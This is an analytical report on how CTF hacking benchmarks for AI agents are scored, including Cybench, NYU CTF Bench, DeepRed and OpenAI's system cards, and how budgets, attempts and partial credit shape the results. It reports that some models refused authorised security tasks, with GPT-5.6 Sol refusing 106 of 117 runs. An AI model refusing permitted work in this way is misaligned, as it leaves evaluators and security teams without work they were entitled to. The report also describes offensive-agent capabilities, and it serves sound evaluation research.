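The example also shows how much the questions can help the agent. The third question includes the name of the file that GPT-4o had just failed to identify, so the agent could continue as if it had answered correctly. The prompt also gives the format of each answer, with an asterisk for every unknown character, which reveals the answer's length. An agent that scores 4/5 therefore may not be able to complete four of the five steps without this help.

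Subtask mode also changes the turn budget. The 40 challenges have 171 subtasks, or about 4.3 each, so at five turns per subtask a guided agent gets about 21 turns per challenge on average and 25 on MOTP, compared with 15 for an unguided agent. But the guided agent can spend only five turns on the flag itself. A difference between the guided and unguided scores therefore reflects both the hints and the turn limits.

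### Eight models and three different winners

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models with these settings. The scores are now out of date, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the metric.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
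| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Each metric has a different leader. In the first two columns, one challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points. Without guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 challenges and GPT-4o solved 5, a difference that could easily be chance with one run each. Across all eight models, guidance raised the number of flags only from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320, and three models found fewer flags with guidance than without it.

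Scores in the subtask column depend partly on how often a model submits an answer. GPT-4o answered only 84 of the 171 subtasks and got 58% of those right. o1-preview was about as accurate, at 60%, but earned far more credit because it submitted 134 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the three, at 69%, but scored below o1-preview because it submitted only 108. Readers who see only the final percentages could mistake a difference in how often the models answered for a difference in skill.

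The averaging method behind a Cybench subtask score needs checking. The leaderboard on Cybench's website averages subtask scores over challenges, so each challenge counts equally however many subtasks it has. The caption of the 2024 results describes the same method, but the single-run figures match the share of all 171 subtasks that each model got right (80 for o1-preview), which gives more weight to challenges with more subtasks. A Stanford database of Zhang and colleagues' results lists different averages, including 25.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.3% for o1-preview. It labels them "fraction of subtasks solved", but every model's figure is within 0.3 points of the mean of the three metrics in the table.

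### The 11-minute ceiling

Without guidance, no model solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Of the challenges with first solve times up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for agents as well as for people. When they weighted challenges by the logarithm of first solve time, so that harder ones counted more, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score fell from 17.5% to 8.4% because it had solved only easier challenges.

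The ceiling depends on both the models and the settings. It stayed the same when two of the models had three attempts and other scaffolds, but the team never tried more than 15 turns. Some failures had little to do with the intended difficulty. In one run on the hardest challenge, the structured bash agent failed to connect to the server it was supposed to attack. The same model connected when it had a more flexible terminal, but still didn't solve the challenge.

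With guidance, GPT-4o appeared to get well past the ceiling, to 52 minutes. That figure comes from MOTP, so it depends on the team's guess about when the organisers released the challenge. MOTP also dates from 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, and is the only challenge solved by a model other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which the team thought contamination was possible. The newly written questions make it less likely that GPT-4o remembered the answers.

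### One scaffold change, two directions

The team then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four scaffolds. The turn and token limits stayed the same, but each model had three attempts at each challenge, and the best result counted. The action-only scaffold drops every field except the action. The pseudoterminal passes keystrokes to a live terminal, so the model can stay logged in to a server or interrupt a slow program. The last scaffold adds web search to structured bash. The table shows the number of challenges solved out of 40.

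| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | GPT-4o, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Action-only | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solve 7 challenges with structured bash, but with the pseudoterminal Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves twice as many as GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of one challenge is weak evidence by itself, but the guided runs show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining four and GPT-4o losing one.

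The logs suggest that GPT-4o had trouble with the pseudoterminal because it did not reliably end its commands with a newline character. A command runs only if the model includes that character, just as a person has to press Enter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included it reliably. In one run, GPT-4o spent eight further turns on commands before it added the newline, more than half of the 15-turn limit, and then left it out again. With a longer limit, GPT-4o's results with the pseudoterminal might have been much better.

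The action-only scaffold did worse for a different reason. One challenge hides its flag in two pieces. A GPT-4o agent with the full set of fields noticed that the first piece was incomplete and kept looking, but the agent submitted an incomplete flag in all three action-only runs. Each run allowed only one submission, so this ended the attempt. The written reflection might have mattered less if the scaffold had allowed a second submission.

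Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o also disappears when each model is scored on its best of three attempts. GPT-4o solved 5 challenges in the single-attempt experiment and 7 with three attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 in both.

### Partial credit from the log

Cybench's questions help the agent. An evaluator can avoid this by letting the agent work unaided and checking the log for milestones afterwards. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, published in April 2026, does this with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges. Each challenge is a complete virtual machine for the agent to break into. The researchers turned a published solution for each one into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first login. They gave each of the ten models three runs per challenge, with up to 60 steps per run.

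GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the highest average, 35%, with a reported range of 29% to 44%. The next four models completed between 20% and 22%, and the weakest completed 5%. Using more tokens did not reliably help. MiMo-V2 Flash used nearly twice as many as GPT-5.1 Codex Max and completed 20%.

These figures are not solve rates, so a score of 35% does not show how many machines the agent could fully take over. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, repeating failed commands or starting over. The ranking leaves out the most expensive models, since the researchers considered only those costing at most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

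The checkpoints are meaningful only if people can agree on them. Four raters labelled 60 logs, with two raters independently assigned to each. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across the whole panel and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.819, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.78. The best automatic grader used Gemini 3 Flash to summarise the log and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the summary. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.72, not far below their agreement with one another.

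This result depended heavily on the summariser. With summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, agreement was worse than chance for all four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. A good judge apparently can't recover evidence that the summary has lost or distorted. The validation logs came from only three models, so the grader could be less accurate for agents that work in other ways.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the score. A published solution may pass over several difficult actions in one sentence, or describe only one of several possible routes. If it breaks the early exploration into many small steps and covers the final attack in a single line, an agent that only explores will score high. The DeepRed researchers saw no alternative routes in the logs they read, but they warn that challenges with several solutions need a separate list of checkpoints for each solution.

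### Where the credit comes from

Splitting the score by phase makes it easier to interpret. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new challenges, with Cybench's as examples, and divided each challenge into automatically scored subtasks. These were grouped into four phases: reconnaissance, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and flag capture. Each of eight models attempted the 48 first-round challenges three times, with 20 minutes and 30 steps per run.

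On average, the models earned 89% of the available credit for reconnaissance but 42% for flag capture. The best model overall, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored 92% on reconnaissance, but they scored 77% and 27% respectively on exploitation. Almost all of these models could look around a system, so giving credit for it raised all the scores without distinguishing the models.

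The gap between the two models therefore depends on what the evaluator counts:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average partial credit, out of 10 | 7.74 | 4.23 | 1.8 |
| pass@3 | 81% | 25% | 3.3 |
| pass^3 | 52% | 10% | 5.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured at least one flag on only a quarter of the challenges but earned 42% of the available credit because it made some progress on the rest. Partial credit reflects this progress, but it also makes the gap between the weaker and stronger models look much smaller than it is for someone who needs the flag, especially someone who needs it every time.

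Guo and colleagues dropped every candidate challenge on which an earlier DeepSeek model got full marks. This keeps the set from being too easy, but the scores then come from challenges chosen partly because one model did not get full marks on them. They also left out GPT-5.6 Sol because it often refused security tasks in trial runs.

### A deliberately small budget

In October 2026, *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used Cybench's subtasks again, this time to test small security models made by Alias Robotics. The company had previously scored models on 33 full Cybench challenges. Each model had three attempts, with up to 300 interactions, 245 minutes and $40 per challenge. By 2026, the company's alias3 solved 28 of the 33 and GPT-5.5 solved 27, so the test no longer separated the strongest models.

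The new protocol goes to the other extreme, giving a model one attempt at each of the 171 subtasks and at most five steps, with extended thinking switched off. Mayoral-Vilches fixed this budget because success rises with the number of attempts, turns and tokens. He argues that a Cybench score published without those settings measures the budget as much as the model. A small disclosed budget gives a minimum that others can reproduce with little compute, and it leaves even the best models room to score higher.

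This design spreads the scores out. The company's 4-billion-parameter model, alias3-micro, solved 21.1% of the subtasks, against 7.6% for the open model it started from. The much larger alias3-max solved 56.1%, and Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4%. The design is sensible for comparing a small model with its own starting point under the same scaffold and limits.

Fixing the budget doesn't make every comparison fair, however. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2% of the 171 subtasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 43.9% of them in 2024 with a much shorter memory. Both had one attempt and five turns per subtask. A model two years newer from the same developer is very unlikely to be worse at CTF challenges, so something else must have lowered the score. Two of the 40 challenge environments were missing from the Opus test, but they probably account for only a small part of the gap. Refusals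 may also have contributed, since Mayoral-Vilches reports that leading models sometimes stopped in the middle of authorised work. Refusals were rare in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues counted five, all by Claude 3 Opus.

Answer parsing can also change a score this small. Kolibri-1, an open model with 78 billion parameters, got 4 subtasks right under Cybench's original rule, which takes the first text that looks like an answer. When Mayoral-Vilches took the answer from the last line instead, the count rose to 9 on the same logs. Most of the model's failures came from the step limit, as it used all five steps without answering on 117 of the 171 subtasks. A five-step budget favors models that answer quickly, and it can't show what a slower model would have done with fifty steps.

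The paper's test of extended thinking shows how partial credit can miss the result that matters most. alias3-max solved 96 subtasks with thinking off and 97 with it on, a rise of 0.6 percentage points, and Mayoral-Vilches concludes that thinking made no significant difference. But in the same runs, the number of challenges it fully completed rose from 13 to 17 out of 40, or 10 percentage points. With one run per setting, the four extra challenges could be luck, but someone looking only at the subtask score would not have seen a difference worth investigating.

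## NYU CTF Bench and the three-dollar limit: capping runs by money

InterCode-CTF and Cybench limited their agents mainly by turns. Researchers using NYU CTF Bench usually limit them by money, and since early 2025 the usual limit has been $3 per run. A dollar limit makes an experiment easy to plan, but the amount of work it buys differs between models and grows as prices fall.

### 200 challenges from one university's contest

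The challenges in *NYU CTF Bench* come from CSAW (Cybersecurity Awareness Week), an annual event at New York University whose preliminary round attracts more than 3,000 students and professionals. The NYU team collected 568 old challenges and had checked 200 by hand when it released the benchmark. Of those 200, 125 come from qualifying rounds and 75 from the harder finals. Each is worth between 1 and 500 points, depending on how difficult its creators thought it was.

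In the original experiment, published in June 2024, each model had five attempts at every challenge, and one success counted as a solve. Each model also had 48 hours for the whole set, to match the conditions of the contest. If run one at a time, the 1,000 runs would get less than three minutes each. The agent also had a limit on rounds (the team's word for turns), and reaching it caused 43% of Claude 3's failures.

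GPT-4 did best but solved only 10 of the 200 challenges (5%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each, and the open models Mixtral and LLaMA solved none. Some of these results looked much better when scored by points. Claude 3 earned 1,500 points on the 2022 final, more than the median human team's 1,321, but solving three 500-point challenges would have been enough to reach that score.

### How $3 became the usual limit

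EnIGMA, the September 2024 agent with special tools for interactive programs, solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As on InterCode-CTF, it had one attempt per challenge under a spending cap.

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao et al., 2025) divides the work among several agents. An auto-prompter explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt. A planner then gives tasks one at a time to executors, each of which starts with an empty conversation and returns a summary. The agents share a budget of $3 per run. The planner is also limited to 30 rounds, which it rarely reached. It can submit another flag after a wrong one, and a run counts as solved if the flag appears anywhere in the conversation, as in Cybench.

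Three months later, *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gave D-CIPHER's executors a searchable database of 1,298 published CTF solutions, excluding any from CSAW. It kept the $3 maximum "for a fair comparison with prior work".

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores on the benchmark in *CyberEvolver*. They ran D-CIPHER on newer open models with its default settings, including the $3 budget, but counted the best of four attempts.

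| Agent | Model | Attempts | Limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 2024 | GPT-4 | 5 | 48 hours per model | 5% |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | Spending cap | 13.5% |
| D-CIPHER, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $3 per run | 19.0% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $3 per run | 22.0% |
| CRAKEN, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $3 per run | 22.0% |
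| D-CIPHER, 2026 | Kimi-K2.5 | 4 | $3 per run | 42.2% |

D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA is partly due to a newer model. Udeshi and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after EnIGMA's results. With this version, the original NYU agent solved 13.0%, almost as many as EnIGMA. It is therefore fairer to judge D-CIPHER's design by comparing its 19.0% with that 13.0%, a difference of 12 challenges with the same model. On Cybench, D-CIPHER led EnIGMA by only one challenge. EnIGMA came out ahead when Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave both agents three attempts at about $3 each on 180 of the NYU challenges.

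Shao and colleagues describe CRAKEN's 22.0% as three points better than earlier work, but they compare it with the version of D-CIPHER that scored 19.0%. D-CIPHER had already reached 22.0% without its auto-prompter. The three-point gap amounts to six challenges, and each figure comes from one run per challenge, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Between 2025 and 2026, D-CIPHER's best score rose from 22.0% to 42.2%, but both the model and the number of attempts changed. Fan and colleagues also ran a much simpler agent on Kimi-K2.5. That agent solved 30.4% of the challenges with one attempt and 38.6% with four. If D-CIPHER gained about as much from the extra attempts, its single-attempt score would have been about 34%. So most of the increase probably came from the newer model.

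### What $3 buys

A $3 limit can constrain one model without affecting another. Udeshi and colleagues found that D-CIPHER's runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often ended because they ran out of money, while the other models most often gave up with money left. A higher limit might have raised Claude's score but would probably have done little for GPT-4o.

The average costs in these studies don't show this, because they cover only solved challenges. D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38 challenges at an average of $0.52, or about $20 in total. That average leaves out the other 162 runs, which could have cost up to $486 in total.

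A money limit gives a cheap model more tokens, but the number of turns rises more slowly. Suppose one model costs $15 per million tokens and another costs $1, with the same price for reading and writing. For $3, an evaluator gets 200,000 tokens from the first and 3 million from the second. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, the numbers of complete turns are:

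| Price per million tokens | No caching | 90% discount on text from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 19 turns | 54 turns |
| $1 | 76 turns | 235 turns |

The cheaper model gets 15 times as many tokens but only about four times as many turns, because the model rereads more text on later turns. Caching nearly triples the number of turns the expensive model gets under the same limit. Two teams that report a $3 cap may therefore have given the same model very different numbers of turns if only one team used caching.

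Extra turns help only if the model can use them. When Udeshi and colleagues replaced D-CIPHER's Claude 3.5 Sonnet executors with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku under the same $3 limit, the score fell from 19.0% to 13.0%.

Falling prices make old and new results harder to compare. Suppose the cost of reaching a given score fell tenfold each year because token prices dropped and newer models needed fewer tokens. After two years, $3 would buy a result that once cost $300, so the same $3 limit would be a much more generous budget.

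### Cost as part of the result

Instead of choosing one limit, evaluators can record what each run costs and report scores at several limits. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did this with 39 Cybench challenges. They argue that tests with very large budgets show what attackers might achieve but say little about which model is practical for everyday security work. Their agents had three runs per challenge, with up to three submissions in each, and the score was the average over all runs. These are some of their results:

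| Model | Limit per run | Solved | Runs refused, of 117 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $40.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 |

With the same $2.10 limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more than Claude Opus 4.8, a much more expensive model. With $0.80, it still did as well as Opus. It averaged 96 tool calls per run at the lower limit, against 24 for Opus, so a limit of 30 turns might well have put Opus ahead.

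Kassianik and colleagues calculated DeepSeek's $0.80 result from the existing logs, counting only the challenges solved before spending reached $0.80. They could do this because the agents didn't know their budget and so couldn't have changed their behaviour to suit it. The same method showed that a lower limit would have made little difference to GPT-5.5, which solved most of its challenges cheaply.

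Refusals can make a model look cheap to run. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, because it refused in 106 of its 117 runs and a refusal costs almost nothing.

The totals also depend on accounting choices. For models available from several providers, Kassianik and colleagues averaged three providers' prices. They sent most requests to one provider so that caching would work, but the share of text that the cache missed still varied from run to run. They did not count the cost of servers, staff or running commands.

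Raising the spending limit helps more on some tasks than on others. Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on 31 questions about recorded cyberattacks, which an agent answers by searching security logs. On these questions, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, whereas going from $0.80 to $2.10 on Cybench had added ten points.

### Four agents tied at 19 out of 30

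Cost can also separate agents that solve the same number of challenges. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested agents on 30 web challenges from the XBOW benchmark, which has no official public solutions. They built three agents on GPT-5. In the simplest, an executor does all the work. The second adds an evaluator that can reject a command before it runs, and the third also has a planner. They limited these agents to 50 steps per run and recorded the cost. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5.

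| Agent | Runs per challenge | Solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 3 | 19/30 | 45/90 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | 3 | 19/30 | 50/90 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 3 | 19/30 | 53/90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 19/30 | 19/30 | $1.26 |

Among the three GPT-5 agents, those with extra parts cost less because they took fewer steps. They were also more reliable. The version with a planner solved 16 challenges in all three runs, compared with 12 for the executor alone. But the planner version averaged more than 15 minutes per run, while the executor averaged less than 6. The cheapest agent was also the slowest, so a strict time limit would have favoured the executor alone.

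Claude Code achieved its tie with one run per challenge, while the others had three. Its success rate per run was 63%, slightly above the planner version's 59%. If the reported costs are averages per run, as the step counts appear to be, the planner version's three runs cost about $1.77 per challenge, more than Claude Code's single run. Bouchari and colleagues ran Claude Code once per challenge because its usage limit allowed only about three challenges a day.

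The weaker model cost more to run. With GPT-4.1, the executor solved only 9 challenges but cost $1.43 on average, compared with $0.90 with GPT-5. It also took more steps, so a tight money limit would have affected GPT-4.1 more.

The shared result of 63% is well below the near-human success rates in earlier reports on similar agents. Bouchari and colleagues point out that those reports did not include reproducible artifacts, such as code and logs, that would let others check them. Without these, it is hard to tell whether the earlier agents were better or had easier challenges, larger budgets or more attempts.

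### Dividing the money among agents

When several agents work on a challenge in turn, the evaluator has to decide how much each may spend and how many may try. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 web challenges, all running on one machine that the agents had to explore. When one agent reaches its spending limit or gets stuck on a challenge, the next takes over with a summary of what the earlier agents learned.

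Rani and colleagues tried three combinations of budget and chain length. The solve counts below follow from the average numbers of agents that they report:

| Budget per agent | Maximum agents | Maximum total | GPT-5.2 solved | Claude Opus 4.5 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10 | $1.50 | 25/40 | 10/40 |
| $0.30 | 7 | $2.10 | 22/40 | 10/40 |
| $1.00 | 4 | $4.00 | 24/40 | 15/40 |

They conclude that larger budgets and more agents do not reliably improve results, and that success depends more on good early reasoning. Solved challenges typically needed only one or two agents, while failed ones used many. But failed attempts use more agents partly because the system adds agents only when earlier ones haven't succeeded.

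The experiment can't isolate the effect of budget, because the budget per agent rose as the number of agents fell. Opus solved five more challenges in the last setting, where the budget per agent was largest, the chain was shortest and the maximum total was highest. Any of these could explain the improvement. The standard for "solved" also seems looser than capturing a flag, since GPT-5.2 found only 7 correct flags in the main experiment on the same 40 challenges.

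The maximum totals in the table are not strict limits either. An agent that is making progress can request more money as many as four times. In one example from the paper, the first agent spent $1.54 after four extensions. The sixth agent found the flag, but the others had already spent $3.75 before it started. With a firm limit of $3 for the whole run, the challenge would have counted as a failure.

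### CTFTiny: trying many settings on 50 challenges

At $3 per run, one pass through the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench can cost up to $600, so testing many settings is expensive. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, therefore made CTFTiny, a subset of 50 challenges. They judged each challenge's difficulty by how many of 12 earlier D-CIPHER and CRAKEN configurations had solved it, then chose a range of difficulties that excluded the trivial and the nearly impossible.

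Scores on CTFTiny are much higher than on the full benchmark. D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 solved 40% of CTFTiny, but only 13.5% of the full set in the CRAKEN study. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on CTFTiny, solving 38 of the 50 challenges (76%). Those 38 are 19% of the full 200, so the 76% is not evidence that it did several times better than earlier models on NYU CTF Bench.

The team used CTFTiny to vary three sampling settings, one at a time, with one run per challenge:

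- **Temperature**, the randomness setting, worked best at 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, the highest value tested, and at 0.6 for GPT-4.1.
- **Top-p** limits the model to its most likely next tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 32 to 34 challenges at most lower values and 38 at 1.0, which removes the restriction.
- **Maximum tokens** limits the length of each response. Both models did best at 4,096. GPT-4.1 solved 20 challenges with that limit but only 10 when the team doubled it to 8,192.

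For Claude Sonnet 4, D-CIPHER's default was best for every setting, with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and 4,096 tokens. All three comparisons include this configuration, with the same score of 38. If that score came from one unusually lucky pass through the 50 challenges, it would have made the default look best all three times. GPT-4.1's drop from 20 to 10 is harder to explain by luck, but its gains from a different temperature or top-p were only one challenge each.

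The study also introduces the CTF Competency Index, which gives partial credit for how closely a run matches an expert's solution. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares summaries of the two and scores the run on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The index is a weighted sum,

CCI = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

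where each F is the score on one factor and the weights w add up to 1. All six weights are equal in this study, so the index is the plain average of the six scores.

The index can rank models differently from the flag count. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro had the higher average index. The team takes this as a sign that Pro reasons in a more structured way, closer to how a human expert does. That may be true, but the index, like DeepRed's checkpoints, can penalise an agent that finds a different route from the expert's. For someone who only needs the flag, Flash was the better model, and also slightly cheaper, averaging $0.26 against $0.33.

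### Money limits or token limits

There are strong practical reasons to limit runs by money. An evaluator knows the maximum bill in advance, and a university group can run the same experiment as a large company. The limit also reflects what users spend. A security team choosing between DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 has little reason to care if the model that solves more challenges for the same price uses many more tokens.

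Measuring runs in money also lets evaluators add up different kinds of work. D-CIPHER can use one model for planning and another for execution, and their tokens have different prices. Some agents also use paid outside services. In the log investigations by Kassianik and colleagues, one type of domain lookup cost $1.29 per request, more than half of their $2.10 per-run limit. A token limit would miss almost all of that expense.

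Token limits are better than dollar limits for tracking capability over several years. A limit of 2.5 million tokens stays the same when a provider cuts its prices or changes its caching discount, so a later team can repeat the experiment with the same limit. With a $3 limit, a newer model may score higher because it is more capable, because it is cheaper, or both.

But a token limit doesn't equalize computing across models. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a large model generally does more computation per token than a small one. A token limit can also stop a cheap model long before a real user would. Under the same $2.10 limit on Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash made about six times as many tool calls as Opus, and a user paying DeepSeek's low prices would have had little reason to stop it early.

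Evaluators can avoid part of this choice by setting a generous limit and logging both tokens and cost. If the log separates new input, cached input and output tokens, others can recalculate the cost with a later price list and work out the score at any lower limit. They can't work out the score at a higher limit, because a run that stopped at $3 doesn't show what the agent would have done with $10.

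## OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards: different challenges and different success metrics

AI developers can spend far more on testing agents than university groups can, and they use the scores to decide which safeguards a new model needs. They publish many of the results in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI selected its own CTF challenges and gave the model many tries at each. Anthropic used Cybench, which originally allowed one run of 15 turns per challenge. In 2026, both companies turned to harder tests.

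### OpenAI's changing set of challenges

The CTF test that OpenAI calls internal uses publicly available challenges, so a model may have seen published solutions. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the set had 172 challenges at the high school, collegiate and professional levels. In the later cards, an OpenAI security expert decides which skill level a challenge requires. At the two upper levels, a solution must combine at least two exploitation steps and require more than copying a textbook example. OpenAI already applied these two rules when it tested its reasoning model o1.

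The test has changed several times since GPT-4o:

| Release | CTF test |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 172 challenges at three levels |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Rebuilt set with newer challenges and without trivial ones |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Professional level only |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Retired |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex, explains the first two changes. OpenAI also meant the rebuilt set of July 2025 to balance the types of challenge across difficulty levels. By December, models had improved so much that it stopped reporting the high-school and collegiate results.

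OpenAI then made a larger change to its challenge set. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), models had fully saturated most of the original challenges, so the company picked 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of compute. Two months later it retired this set too, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, had scored 96.7%.

A plot of OpenAI's CTF scores over time therefore combines results from at least three sets of challenges, so a model can score lower in a later system card without being less capable.

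The way OpenAI chose the 63 challenges also affects comparisons between models on that set. If GPT-5.3-Codex had a 30% chance of solving a challenge, it would fail all five of its runs about 17% of the time, and the challenge would then look much harder for it than it is. A set chosen this way includes some challenges on which the older model did badly by chance. If the evaluator reuses those runs as the older model's score, that score will be too low and the next model's improvement will look too large. A fresh set of runs for the older model avoids most of this problem.

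Scores on Cyber Range, another OpenAI test, show how much changing the set of scenarios can affect a result. The agent attacks a simulated network instead of a single program. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 73%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported 53% for the same model. It had passed the same eight scenarios but failed all four new ones, which brought the total to 15. The cards list the result for each scenario, so readers can recalculate the totals.

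GPT-5.2 Thinking's score fell from 64% to 47% because the calculation counts missing results as failures. The March table has no result for the model on the four new scenarios, and 47% is 7 passes out of all 15. OpenAI published no comparable list of results for its CTF challenges, so readers can't check those scores the same way.

### Sixteen runs and pass@12

OpenAI's system cards from December 2025 to May 2026 all describe its CTF method in almost the same words. The agent uses a scaffold to run commands on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. It gets 16 runs at each challenge, and OpenAI reports pass@12.

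With 16 runs recorded, the standard formula gives partial credit for a challenge that the agent solves only once or twice:

| Successful runs out of 16 | pass@12 for that challenge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 5 or more | 100% |

An agent that solves a challenge twice in 16 runs therefore gets almost as much credit as one that solves it every time.

The cards don't make clear whether OpenAI used this formula. They describe the score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is a run. The standard formula averages over every possible set of 12 runs. If OpenAI instead picked the best 12 of the 16, the score would be the share of challenges solved at least once in 16 runs. The two methods' scores could differ by several points on a benchmark where the agent solves many challenges only once.

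The GPT-5.6 card no longer includes this description, and it gives neither the number of runs nor k. Its score of 96.7% doesn't match any whole number of solved challenges out of 63, since 61 would be 96.8% and 60 would be 95.2%. Either the score averages fractional results such as those in the table, or it leaves out some of the 63 challenges. For instance, 58 out of 60 is 96.7%.

Scores also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests at a higher reasoning effort than the released model uses, meaning the model reasons for longer before it acts. At that setting, GPT-5.5 Instant did better on the CTFs than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Testing at higher effort is a sensible way to find the most a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the model would do for an ordinary user.

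None of these cards gives a limit on turns, tokens, time or money for a CTF run, or the number of flags the agent may submit. The cards from December to May also omit the number of professional-level challenges. The GPT-5.6 card gives the number of challenges but no longer gives the number of runs.

The GPT-5.2-Codex card reports that, for a biology test in which the model could browse the web, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and reviewed every flagged run by hand. The card's CTF description mentions no such precautions and doesn't specify whether the agent could go online, although the challenges are public.

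### From 27% to 76% in three months

In late 2025, OpenAI warned that future models might reach a dangerous level of hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the CTF scores behind the warning rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

The challenges were probably the same. According to the GPT-5.2-Codex card, OpenAI rebuilt the CTF set in July, before releasing GPT-5, and the changes listed for August and November affected only Cyber Range. But neither figure comes with a difficulty level, number of runs or budget.

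The agents differed in at least one important way. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use compaction to continue past the limit of its context window. OpenAI credits compaction for part of GPT-5.2-Codex's high CTF score, so part of the rise from 27% to 76% may have come from longer useful runs.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, a test based on known flaws in real web applications. The card notes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work across several context windows, which it does through compaction. The models also differ in other ways, so the 11 points do not measure the effect of compaction alone. OpenAI would have to run the same model with and without compaction to isolate that effect.

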